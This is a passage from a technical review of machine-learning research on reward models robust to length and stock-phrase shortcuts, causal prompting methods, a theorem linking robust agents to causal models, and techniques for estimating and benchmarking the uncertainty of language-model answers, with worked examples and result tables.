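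−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

This is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 1.13 when they differ by 2, so the model learns not to reward length when neither answer addresses the question. It could in principle still reward length in relevant answers, so the case for the method depends on test results.

The main baselines were an ordinary reward model and RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs. The table shows the percentage of pairs that reward models ranked correctly on the RewardBench benchmark. These models were built on Google's Gemma-2-9B and compare two answers directly.

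| Method | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2 | 97.9 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 |
| RRM | 82.5 | 97.1 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 |
| Crome | 87.8 | 97.5 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

Crome's average was 1.1 to 5.5 points above RRM's across three base models and two ways of scoring answers. Most of the improvement was in safety and reasoning. Crome did worse than RRM on chat in five of the six comparisons and on hard chat in three, by up to 3.3 points.

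Srivastava and colleagues also tested the models on inputs with paraphrases, irrelevant text and other changes that preserve meaning. Crome beat the baselines on 21 of 23 kinds of change. But its accuracy fell by 19.8% relative to the unchanged benchmark, only slightly less than RRM's 21.5%. Crome was more accurate than RRM on the unchanged benchmark and kept most of that lead.

### Reward models that ignore length and flattery

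*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) changes the reward model itself. Its method, CausalRM, splits the activation that summarises a response into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part, and computes the reward from the causal part alone. A second predictor is trained to predict people's preferences from the non-causal part, while the split is adjusted to make it fail. A decoder must be able to reconstruct the original activation from both parts, and a further penalty limits how much information the causal part can carry.

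The baselines include InfoRM, which has a similar limit on information but no split, and GoalRM, which learns representations of the goal of a response. The first four columns give the percentage of pairs ranked correctly. "New" datasets come from sources not used in training.

| Reward model | Maths, familiar | Maths, new | Dialogue, familiar | Dialogue, new | Change with a planted phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
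| Standard | 67.9 | 83.0 | 70.6 | 59.7 | −11.4 |
| GoalRM | 68.3 | 82.2 | 71.1 | 60.7 | −8.9 |
| InfoRM | 66.1 | 82.5 | 70.8 | 59.8 | −4.0 |
| CausalRM | 70.1 | 85.6 | 72.3 | 62.3 | −1.7 |

CausalRM has the best average in every column, though the standard model did better on three individual datasets, by 1.8 points on the MATH benchmark and by less on the other two. Language models trained against CausalRM also solved more maths problems, with 74.0% on familiar datasets compared with 72.5% for GoalRM and 67.8% for the standard reward model. InfoRM had resisted the planted phrase fairly well, but the language model trained against it solved only 48.0%, down from 66.9% before this training.

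The last column shows the results of the researchers' flattery test. They added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones, then measured accuracy on familiar dialogue data where the phrase appeared equally often in preferred and rejected answers. This tests whether the reward model learns to score a stock phrase highly, but not whether it gives higher scores to answers that agree with a user's false belief, which is the more worrying kind of flattery.

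In the length test, CausalRM's average reward hardly varied with the length of the answer, while the other models gave higher rewards to shorter ones. But Yang and colleagues compared different answers, and the longer ones may belong to harder problems. Lengthening the same answer without changing its content would have measured the effect of length directly.

It is also unclear why the "causal" part should contain causes. Training moves whatever predicts preferences out of the non-causal part. If length predicts preferences in the training data, it should end up in the causal part unless the limit on information removes it. InfoRM's result suggests that this limit accounts for much of the gain in robustness, since with the limit alone the drop was 4.0 points instead of 11.4. The experiments are good evidence that CausalRM is more robust to some shortcuts, but weaker evidence that it has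 found the causes of human preference.

### Causal adjustment in prompts

Other researchers leave the model unchanged and use causal formulas to choose among its answers. The adjustment formula for the patients in the drug example required a measured confounder. Front-door adjustment allows for an unmeasured one, provided that the cause acts only through an intermediate variable that researchers can observe, and that the confounder does not affect this variable directly. For a language model, the cause is the question Q, the intermediate variable is the written reasoning R, and the outcome is the answer A. The supposed confounder is bias that the model picked up in training. The formula is

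P(A | do(Q)) = Σ_r P(r | Q) · Σ_q P(A | r, q) · P(q)

where q runs over possible questions. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Large Language Models via Adaptive Causal Prompting with Sketch-of-Thought*, turn this into a procedure called ACPS:

1. The model writes many short sketches of its reasoning, with varying amounts of randomness.
2. A clustering algorithm groups similar sketches, and each group's weight is its share of the total.
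3. For one sketch from each group, the researchers add similar worked examples to the prompt and query the model several more times.
4. They multiply each group's weight by the share of its new replies that give a certain answer, and add up the results.

Suppose three groups contain 60%, 30% and 10% of the sketches, and the answer "18" appears in 40%, 90% and 80% of their new replies. Weighted by group size, its score is 0.24 + 0.27 + 0.08 = 0.59, so it wins even if the largest group originally pointed to another answer.

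The table shows the percentage of questions OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo answered correctly on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents. Causal Prompting is an earlier front-door method.

| Method | GSM8K | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote over sampled reasoning | 62.0 | 54.7 |
| Causal Prompting | 84.2 | 57.1 |
| ACPS without the causal weighting | 78.6 | 55.9 |
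| ACPS | 81.5 | 61.3 |

ACPS beats a majority vote on both tasks but does worse than the earlier method on GSM8K. It also does worse than a majority vote on harder maths problems with Ministral-3B, a small model. On GSM8K, most of the gain over a majority vote remains without the causal weighting, so that part probably comes from the worked examples and additional queries. On HotpotQA, the weighting accounts for most of the gain.

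The causal argument is weaker than these results. Users choose the question, so running the model on it is already an intervention. Li and colleagues also treat the question as fixed and drop the sum over q, although they intend the worked examples to approximate its effect. The remaining expression, Σ_r P(r | Q) · P(A | r, Q), equals P(A | Q) by the ordinary rules of probability, and a majority vote already estimates that. The front-door condition is also doubtful because it requires the question to affect the answer only through the written reasoning, yet models use hints that don't appear in that reasoning and can solve two-step questions without writing out any steps.

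Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks in Large Language Models*, designed a version for questions that come with supporting documents. They replace important names in the documents, run the model again, and favour lines of reasoning whose answer changes. This sensibly rewards answers that depend on the documents rather than the model's memory. But the formula calls for the probability of an answer, and they use the share of answers that change instead.

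With GPT-3.5 Turbo, their method gave exactly the right answer to 48.4% of questions across four datasets, compared with 45.3% for a majority vote and 47.0% for the best earlier causal method. It was also less sensitive to noise. Adding irrelevant text to science questions reduced the accuracy of Meta's Llama 3 by 0.8 points with their method and 4.1 with a majority vote. The method needs 30 samples of reasoning per question, plus further runs on the altered documents. Both studies used small or old models, so they provide little evidence about whether current ones would benefit.

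### Must a robust agent have a causal model?

Robustness and causality are also linked in theory. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that any agent that makes good decisions under a large enough set of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment. The result holds regardless of the agent's architecture or training.

The proof recovers the causal model from the agent's decisions. Suppose X and Y are each 0 or 1, and the agent earns a point for guessing Y correctly. We tell the agent that someone will set X to 1 with probability m, and otherwise set Y to 0. If setting X to 1 makes Y equal 1 with probability 0.8, the chance that Y is 1 is 0.8m. An optimal agent switches its guess from 0 to 1 when this chance passes one half, at m = 0.625. An observer who sees the switch can calculate the probability that Y is 1 when X is set to 1,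 which is 0.5/0.625 = 0.8, without seeing Y. Similar experiments that set X to 0 show whether X affects Y.

The theorem extends this to all the variables that affect the agent's reward, including any it can't observe. Regret is how far an agent's expected reward falls short of the best possible. The decisions determine the causal graph and its probabilities exactly when regret is zero, and approximately when it is small. The approximation's error grows in proportion to the regret, and it may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to make decisions with small regret.

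The assumptions are demanding:

- The agent's decision must not affect the environment variables that determine its reward. This fits a classifier, but not a robot.
- The best decision must depend on how the environment behaves, so that changes matter.
- The agent must cope with every mixture of local interventions, which are changes to a variable that do not depend on the others, and it must do so for every relevant variable.
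- The agent knows which change has occurred. This makes its task easier, so the theorem also covers agents that succeed without being told.

The theorem also excludes a negligible set of finely balanced environments. Richens and Everitt expected the first assumption could be relaxed, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up that extends the result to agents whose decisions do affect the environment.

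Here, "learned a causal model" means that someone could work out the model from the agent's decisions. It doesn't mean that the agent's activations contain a graph that a probe could find. No current foundation model is known to meet the third condition, so the theorem doesn't show that any has a complete causal model. An agent that handles fewer changes may have learned only part of one.

### The case for scale and varied data

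Binkyte and colleagues cite this theorem in support of causal methods, but it fits equally well with the view that developers should train large models on varied data and let them learn whatever structure they need. If robustness requires a causal model, then any training that produces a robust agent will also produce the causal model, without anyone specifying a causal graph. Richens and Everitt note that agents trained without explicit causal models already adapt to many tasks. They also describe a small language model that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and developed an internal representation of the board. When researchers altered this representation, the model's predictions changed to match, even for positions outside its training data.

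Several of the results above suggest that training on data from more environments may improve robustness as much as building in causal structure. Invariant risk minimisation needs many environments, and with enough of them ordinary training may do as well. In the readmission simulation, adding hospitals to the training data improved performance on the unseen hospital more than using the true causal graph did. Adding data also avoids the risk of building in a wrong graph, which would make a model ignore information it should use.

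But more data helps only if it breaks the misleading correlations. If every hospital used portable scanners for its sickest patients, the mark on the X-ray would look like an invariant predictor of severe illness, however many hospitals contributed data. Targeted edits such as Crome's can supply the missing variation.

Fairness is harder to achieve through scale alone. In an earlier paper, Binkyte and colleagues discuss COMPAS, a dataset in which Black defendants were more likely to be rated at high risk of reoffending. They suggest that a causal model might trace part of this difference to heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods. More records from the same neighbourhoods would reproduce the pattern more precisely. A model trained on them could predict future arrests well and still treat the extra policing as evidence about the defendant.

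## How is the uncertainty of a generated answer estimated?

Even a robust model makes mistakes, and someone who receives a single answer needs to know whether it is one of them. The most obvious clue is the probability that the model gave its text, but this is the probability of one particular wording. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Scotland could give four replies:

| Reply | Probability |
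|---|---|
| "Edinburgh" | 30% |
| "It is Edinburgh." | 25% |
| "The capital of Scotland is Edinburgh." | 25% |
| "Glasgow" | 20% |

A model can give the answer "Edinburgh" an 80% probability overall even when no single reply has more than a 30% chance, because differently worded replies can give the same answer. Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation with Large Language Models*, use a similar example to separate three sources of variation: how the user phrases the question, which tokens the model samples, and how a reader interprets the reply. Anyone who reports an uncertainty score should say which of these varied.

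The score also depends on the temperature, the number by which the model divides its token scores before the softmax. Token scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the top token a probability of 87% at temperature 0.5, 67% at temperature 1 and 51% at temperature 2. Herbold and Lemmerich point out that changing the temperature amounts to using a different model.

### Where in the model to look

Liang and colleagues sort uncertainty methods by the stage of the computation each method uses. "Hidden state" is the usual name for an activation in the running vector that passes through the layers.

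| Stage | What the score uses | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| Components | What each attention head and feed-forward network adds to the running vector | Access to the model's internals |
| Hidden states | The running vector itself, at one or more layers | Access to the model's internals |
| Token probabilities | The output of the softmax | An interface that returns probabilities |
| Meanings | The distribution of answers, whatever their wording | Generated text, and usually a way to compare answers |

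Each stage is a function of the one before it, so it can lose information about the computation but can't add any. For example, the hidden state is the sum of the components' contributions, and different contributions can have the same sum. The model also rescales the final hidden state before computing probabilities, so doubling the vector's length doesn't change them. Grouping answers by meaning then discards their wording.

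Whether lost information matters depends on what the score is for. If two hidden states lead to the same distribution of meanings, but the answer is right in one case and wrong in the other, any score based only on meanings will be the same for both. Liang and colleagues illustrate this with a maths question on which a small model's sampled answers agreed on a wrong result, although its hidden state lay near a direction associated with uncertainty. On a question of opinion, the token probabilities were spread over many phrasings of a single view, so it was useful to discard the differences in wording, which were only noise.

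An earlier stage contains at least as much information as a later one, but a method still has to extract it. Grouping answers by meaning uses outside knowledge of language, which can make the remaining information much easier to use. Estimating uncertainty from an earlier stage is therefore not always better.

### The probability of the text

The probability of an answer is a product over its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum. The usual score is the negative of that sum, the negative log-likelihood:

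NLL = −Σₜ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The model computes these probabilities anyway, so the score takes almost no extra computation. But commercial interfaces only sometimes return them. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for the five most likely candidates for each token, but it returned only one.

Long answers score badly because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. A three-token answer with a probability of 0.8 per token has a total probability of 0.51. A twelve-token answer with 0.9 per token has a total of 0.28, even though each of its tokens is more probable. Length normalisation divides the NLL by the number of tokens, which gives 0.22 for the short answer and 0.11 for the long one, reversing their order. Perplexity, another common score, is the exponential of this average.

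Averaging creates a different problem, because it can hide uncertainty about an important token. In a ten-token sentence, for example, the name of a city might have a probability of 0.5 and the other nine tokens 0.99. The sentence's normalised score is 0.08, so it looks more certain than either answer above, although the model had an even chance of naming another city. Some methods therefore give more weight to tokens that matter to the meaning. Others split the answer into claims and score each one separately.

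All these formulas assume that the model writes from left to right. Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill in many tokens in parallel over several rounds, so they don't directly provide the probabilities these formulas use. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Diffusion Models*, Vazhentsev, Smirnov and colleagues (2026) hide random tokens of the finished answer and measure the probability the model assigns to them, which estimates an upper bound on the NLL. They also measure how far the intermediate drafts differ in meaning from the final text. This requires no additional answers, because the drafts already exist.

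### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures the spread of a model's answers over distinct meanings. It takes three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same prompt.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other. A small language model trained to judge entailment usually decides this.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups' shares.

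With N answers, of which |Cₖ| fall in group k, Pawar and colleagues write the score as

SE = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ, where pₖ = |Cₖ| / N

Suppose we ask a model ten times which city was the capital of Brazil in 1950. Six replies name Rio de Janeiro in various wordings, three name Brasília, and one names Salvador. The entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when it is calculated with natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits. Ten answers with the same meaning would have an entropy of 0, and ten with different meanings would have an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.30 nats.

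Two answers belong in the same group only if each entails the other, because a vague answer can follow from a precise one. "Rio de Janeiro" entails "a city on the coast", but not the reverse, so they belong in separate groups.

This version counts the answers in each group, so it needs only text. The original version weights each group by the probabilities of its members, so it also needs token probabilities. Both versions require a lot of computation. With ten samples, the model writes ten answers to score one question, and comparing every pair in both directions takes 90 entailment checks.

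Ten samples can also miss a meaning. A meaning with a probability of 5% will be absent about 60% of the time. Missed meanings make the estimated entropy too low on average. The Good–Turing correction estimates the probability of unseen meanings from the share of samples whose meaning occurred only once, which is one in ten in the Brazil example.

Semantic entropy also depends on the rule for grouping answers, so two researchers could compute different values from the same ten answers. Pawar and colleagues replaced the entailment test with embeddings, vectors that represent the meaning of a text, and grouped answers whose vectors were similar enough. They chose the similarity threshold separately for each dataset, between 0.80 and 0.95.

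### Similarity without hard groups

Sometimes answers can't be grouped cleanly by meaning. For example, "about 1900" is close in meaning to both "1900" and "1902", but "1900" and "1902" are different answers. Instead of grouping answers, graded methods give each pair a similarity between 0 and 1.

One such method computes the von Neumann entropy. It puts the similarities in a table with a row and a column for each answer, and divides every entry by the number of answers. The eigenvalues of this matrix, λ₁ to λ_N, add up to 1 and take the place of the groups' shares:

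VNE = −Σᵢ λᵢ ln λᵢ

For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. If s is 0.8, they are 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.33. A hard grouping with a threshold of 0.75 would put the two answers in one group, giving an entropy of 0, while a threshold of 0.85 would separate them, giving 0.69. When every similarity is either 0 or 1 and the groups are consistent, the graded score equals the ordinary one, so a split of 6, 3 and 1 again gives 0.90.

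Other methods treat the answers as points in a network and measure how well connected the points are. Herbold and Lemmerich describe the two approaches as hard and soft clustering and show that they are closely related. The soft version still depends on the tool that measures similarity, and it needs as many samples as the hard version.

Semantic entropy, hard or graded, is calculated for the question, so every answer to it gets the same score. In the Brazil example, "Rio de Janeiro" and "Salvador" both receive 0.90. Judging a single answer requires a score that depends on that answer, such as the share of samples that agree with it. The CoCoA method multiplies the answer's NLL by its average dissimilarity to the other samples, so the uncertainty score is high when the model assigned the answer low probability and the samples disagree with it.

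### Asking the model

The easiest method is to ask the model how confident it is. It may reply with a number or a phrase such as "almost certain". This verbal confidence requires no token probabilities or repeated sampling, and the method works with any chatbot.

A model's stated confidence is generated text, so it can be wrong like any other output. One model gave Shorinwa and colleagues a false figure for Antarctica's record low temperature, along with the statement that it was "100% confident". Some developers have tried to make stated confidence more accurate through training, for example by rewarding a model when its confidence matches its results. Others leave the model unchanged and prompt it to consider alternative answers before it gives a confidence score.

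A related method shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is true, and uses the probability of the token "True" as the confidence. Kadavath and colleagues introduced this score, P(True), in 2022. If "True" has a probability of 0.62 and "False" 0.31, with the rest on other tokens, then P(True) is 0.62, or 0.67 if we rescale those two probabilities to sum to 1. The method requires one short extra run of the model and access to token probabilities.

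Greedy decoding discards the probability a model assigns to its answer. A model that gives "True" a probability of 0.55 outputs the same word as one that gives it 0.99, so a reader can't tell them apart from the text alone.

Most researchers compare a model's verbal confidence with how often it is right, but some compare it with how consistently the model answers. A model that always gives the same wrong answer and claims to be certain fails the first test but passes the second.

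### Probes on hidden states

A probe can predict from a hidden state whether the answer is wrong. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a learned weight, adds the results, and converts the total into a probability:

P(wrong) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A total of 1.4, for example, becomes a probability of 80%. Training a probe requires labelled examples and access to the hidden states. After that, each prediction takes one multiplication per number, and the model needs to run only once.

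The methods differ mainly in where the labels come from:

- **Known answers.** Researchers mark the model's answers as right or wrong against a reference. Azaria and Mitchell trained an early probe of this kind.
- **Repeated attempts.** Kadavath and colleagues trained a predictor of whether a model knows the answer to a question, with labels based on how its sampled answers turned out.
- **Another score.** Semantic entropy probes learn to predict semantic entropy. Researchers pay for the repeated samples during training, and users then get an estimate from one run.

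An uncertainty score only has to predict errors, so it matters less here than in the study of mechanisms whether the model itself uses the information a probe finds. But a probe may learn which topics the model often gets wrong instead of detecting uncertainty about a particular answer. It could then fail on new topics, much as the scanner mark failed at a new hospital.

Some methods estimate uncertainty from hidden states without labels. One samples several answers and measures how widely their hidden states are scattered. This resembles semantic entropy but doesn't need a separate test of whether the answers mean the same thing. Other methods use attention weights, which measure how much each attention head draws on each part of the prompt. Several train a classifier on these weights to detect answers that the supplied documents don't support.

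### Several versions of one model

The split of total uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts requires a distribution over model parameters. A full Bayesian treatment is too expensive for a large model, so researchers usually vary only a small update to its weights. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps the original weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

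If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin matrices B and A have rank 8, they contain 65,536 numbers in total, compared with 16.8 million in W₀. Because each update is so small, a researcher can train several from different random starting points and treat them as an ensemble.

Suppose two versions give "yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. Their average is 0.6, which has an entropy of 0.97 bits. The separate predictions have entropies of 0.47 and 0.88 bits, which average 0.68. The remaining 0.30 bits measure the disagreement between the versions and serve as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

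Bayesian versions of LoRA learn a distribution over the small update instead of a handful of fixed updates. The Laplace method trains one update and fits a bell curve around it, while BLoB learns the centre and spread together during training. Monte Carlo dropout, an alternative that takes less compute, switches off random parts of the network on each run. All of these methods need access to the weights, and the model must run once for every version. For long answers, the user must also choose whether to compare the versions' answers token by token or by meaning.

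### Treating examples in a prompt as data

A prompt often contains worked examples, such as news snippets labelled with their topics, followed by a new snippet to classify. Learning the task from these examples is called in-context learning. *Estimating the Hallucination Rate of Generative AI* (Jesson, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) treats the examples as data from an unknown mechanism f, which determines the probability of each answer to each query. The more clearly the examples reveal f, the less likely the model should be to give an answer that f would rarely produce.

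They define a hallucination as an answer outside the set that f makes likely. For a chosen ε, this set has a probability of at least 1 − ε under f. If f were known, the true hallucination rate would be the chance that the model's answer falls outside the set. Since f is unknown, the posterior hallucination rate averages over the mechanisms that remain plausible given the examples D:

PHR(x) = E[P(y is outside the likely set of f and x) | D]

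Here y is the model's answer to the query x. A language model can generate more examples, but it doesn't provide a list of plausible mechanisms. With endless examples from a mechanism, we could in effect work out the mechanism, so our uncertainty about it is the same as our uncertainty about the examples we haven't seen. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) describes the general form of this idea, which is called the martingale posterior.

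The procedure has four steps:

1. The model continues the prompt with imagined examples, both queries and answers.
2. With these added to the prompt, it answers the real query many times. The probabilities of these answers set the boundary of the likely set.
3. With the original prompt, it answers the query again many times. The estimate is the share of these answers whose probability under the extended prompt falls below the boundary.
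4. The researchers repeat this with new imagined examples and average the results.

Suppose the original prompt gives a snippet about canoeists the label "Sports" with a probability of 75%, "Olympics" 15% and "Other" 10%. Adding one set of imagined examples changes these probabilities to 90%, 6% and 4%. If ε is 0.05, only "Other" falls outside the likely set, so the rate for this set of examples is 10%. If ε is 0.75, only "Sports" falls inside, so the rate is 25%. Jesson and colleagues used a high ε to predict ordinary errors, where only one label counts as right.

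The method needs token probabilities and a lot of computation. In the language experiments, ten sets of five imagined examples were generated and 50 answers were sampled with each prompt, for a total of 1,000 short answers per query. The estimate followed the error rate closely on three tasks, including news topics and the sentiment of film reviews. It diverged on three others where the model, Llama-2-7B, did little better than guessing.

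Jesson and colleagues identify two strong assumptions in the method. The examples must come from a fixed mechanism, so that their order carries no information, and the model's predictions must match those of a Bayesian who learns from them. *Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?* (2024) also lists identifiability among the conditions of the theorem behind the method, since even endless examples would not be enough to tell apart two mechanisms that produce the same data.

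### Do language models satisfy the assumption?

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested the martingale property, a consequence of the second assumption, in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* Under this property, a Bayesian's predictions must stay the same on average when they imagine further data, because imagined data contain no new evidence.

If a coin has come up heads twice in three tosses, a Bayesian who initially considered every bias equally likely gives the next toss a 3/5, or 0.6, probability of heads. Imagining that toss as heads would raise the probability for the following toss to 4/6, and imagining it as tails would lower it to 3/6. The weighted average is still 0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6. If a language model also started at 0.6 but moved to 0.8 after generating a head and 0.5 after generating a tail, its average would be 0.68. Falck and colleagues call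 this an introspective hallucination, because the model's average probability of heads would have changed based only on tosses it generated itself.

Falck and colleagues had several models continue sequences of simulated data and compared the continuations with those of a Bayesian reference model. When given 50 observations resembling coin flips and asked to generate 25 more, most models stayed within the expected range, though GPT-4 often did not. Models left that range more often when they generated 100 observations. On data from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on short texts about symptoms and disease. The researchers also checked whether uncertainty shrank at the proper rate as observations accumulated, and found that it shrank too slowly in Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5.

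They conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Jesson and colleagues reply that the tests are stringent and that the Bayesian view is still useful in practice. Their language experiments added only five imagined examples, and short continuations did best in the coin tests. Five examples may reveal little about the mechanism, however. Longer continuations would reveal more if the model did not drift. A model with a 1% chance of drifting at each step would have a 5% chance of drifting at least once over five steps and a 63% chance over 100.

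Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that exact Bayesian prediction is ruled out, partly because reordering the examples changes a model's predictions. But they find that after 256 binary symbols, Qwen2.5-7B's next-symbol predictions were on average only 0.020 bits worse than a Bayesian's, after mixing in 1% uniform guessing. They also prove that averaging a model's predictions over different orders of the examples can only reduce this gap.

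This result supports the Bayesian view of a single prediction more than it supports the posterior hallucination rate. Chlon and colleagues gave the model sequences from a known source, whereas Jesson's method relies on sequences that the model generates itself, so small errors can affect later predictions. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) proposes a way to stabilise a model's successive predictions so that they have the martingale property. Predictions with this property would be coherent but could still be wrong.

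### What the scores cannot see

Each score gives the same value in some cases that a user would want to tell apart, even with unlimited samples.

| Score | Cases it cannot tell apart |
|---|---|
| Probability of the text | One answer with many possible wordings, and several competing answers |
| Semantic entropy, hard or graded | Samples that agree on the truth, and samples that agree on the same mistake |
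| Verbal confidence | "90%" based on evidence inside the model, and "90%" out of habit |
| P(True) | A fact, and a misconception that the model considers equally likely to be true |
| Linear probe | Hidden states that differ only in directions the probe ignores |
| Ensemble of small updates | Agreement because the data settled the question, and agreement because every version inherited the same error from W₀ |
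| Posterior hallucination rate | A model that has worked out the right task, and one that has settled just as firmly on the wrong one |

Semantic entropy can also be misleadingly high when the answers are correct. If we ask for the name of any city in Scotland, ten different correct answers score as high as ten different guesses. The score measures only how varied the answers are, so we have to consider the question to judge whether that variety is a bad sign.

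Combining scores catches some of the errors that a single score misses. Pawar and colleagues use token probabilities when all the samples fall into one group, since a model may repeat a mistake while giving its words fairly low probabilities. If the probabilities are also high, both scores miss the error.

No combination of a model's hidden states, token probabilities and distribution of answers can reveal an error that depends only on the world outside the model. Suppose a town elects a new mayor after a model's training ends. If the model is asked for the mayor's name the day before the election and again the day after the new mayor takes office, it receives the same prompt and performs the same computation. All three signals are identical, but the answer is right on the first day and wrong on the second. Detecting the change requires a source outside the model.

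## Do uncertainty scores pick out wrong answers?

No score computed from the model can detect errors that depend only on events outside it. To test how well a score detects other errors, researchers run the model on questions with known answers, mark each reply right or wrong, and compute the AUROC. This is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the wrong answer has the higher uncertainty score. If three right answers have scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have scores of 0.4 and 0.9, the wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

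Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, presented semantic entropy as a way to detect what they called "confabulations", answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, which they described as only a subset of hallucinations. The score does well on short factual questions with a single answer. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, tested it with six small open models on trivia questions from TriviaQA and measured 0.73 to 0.91 on a ranking measure interpreted like AUROC.

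### Results across methods and tasks

Detectors score lower when the tests cover more kinds of task. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, using the same generated answers for every detector. The table shows their AUROC averaged over four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. SelfCheckGPT checks whether the model's other sampled answers contradict the one being tested.

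| Score | Question answering | Summaries | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Verbal confidence | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Perplexity | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| P(True) | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Probe trained on labelled answers | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

Semantic entropy required five extra samples per question but did no better than perplexity, which requires none. The probe also reached 0.89 on tool use. But it was trained on 60% of each dataset and tested on similar questions, while the methods it beat used no labels. Access to a model's internals doesn't guarantee a good detector, since another method that uses hidden states averaged only 0.57 on the smallest Llama model.

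The ranking also changes from study to study. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 methods on trivia, school maths and code, and two scores based on the network of similarities between samples did best overall. P(True) is near the top of the table above but came close to the bottom in a comparison, described below, on three newer reasoning models.

Two uncertainty scores with similar averages may not flag the same answers. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering*, tested Qwen2.5-32B on a science quiz and took the 10% of questions that each method rated most uncertain. The sets for semantic entropy and P(True) had a Jaccard index of 0.08, compared with about 0.05 for two random sets of that size.

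### Answer length as a rival

A detector should at least beat the simplest alternative, counting tokens. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, tested this on Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral 1.1, which all write out their reasoning before answering. They used 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks. To remove the influence of length, they sorted the answers into ten bins by token count and computed the AUROC within each bin.

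| Score | AUROC, all answers | AUROC, answers of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.686 | 0.524 |
| P(True) | 0.567 | 0.556 |
| Average token entropy | 0.673 | 0.658 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.678 | 0.660 |
| TokUR, five extra runs | 0.696 | 0.602 |
| U-Lens | 0.711 | 0.693 |

Answer length alone picked out wrong answers as well as semantic entropy did. TokUR, which perturbs the model's weights and compares the results, lost most of its advantage among answers of similar length, so much of what it had detected was probably length.

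The likely explanation is that hard problems cause both long reasoning and wrong answers, so length predicts errors without causing them. A company can still use length to flag doubtful answers, since counting tokens takes almost no compute, and the relevant figure for that use is 0.686. The figures within bins show whether a score that takes more compute would add any information beyond length.

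U-Lens, Braun and colleagues' own method, measures how far an activation at the end of the reasoning points towards words of doubt and away from words of certainty, and multiplies this by the average token entropy. It needs no labels and had the best AUROC within bins on all three models. Braun and colleagues also added the doubt directions to the model's activations, which could make it hesitate even on simple questions. This is better evidence that the directions affect what the model writes than a correlation would be, but it doesn't show that they track every kind of error.

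Length also rivals established uncertainty methods at predicting errors in systems of several cooperating agents. In *UMAS* (2026), length had an AUROC of 0.66 across 20 settings, while the reported margins imply about 0.63 for the strongest established method. The paper's own method scored 0.74, or 0.69 among answers of similar length. How well length predicts errors depends on the task. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.965 for length on one benchmark, with a model that had no reasoning training, and attributes such differences to the format of the answers.

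### Labels that share the score's bias

Testing an uncertainty score requires labelling each answer right or wrong, and errors in those labels can favour some scores over others. Many studies label answers using ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap between an answer and a reference. Suppose the reference is "Edinburgh" and the model replies "The capital of Scotland is Edinburgh". All of the reference appears in the reply, but only one of the reply's six words matches, so ROUGE-L, which combines these two fractions, is 2 × (1 × 1/6) / (1 + 1/6) = 0.29. Several studies count anything below 0.5 as wrong, so they would mark this correct reply as an error. Longer replies also tend to have lower probability, so an uncertainty score based on probability would appear to detect an error that the model never made.

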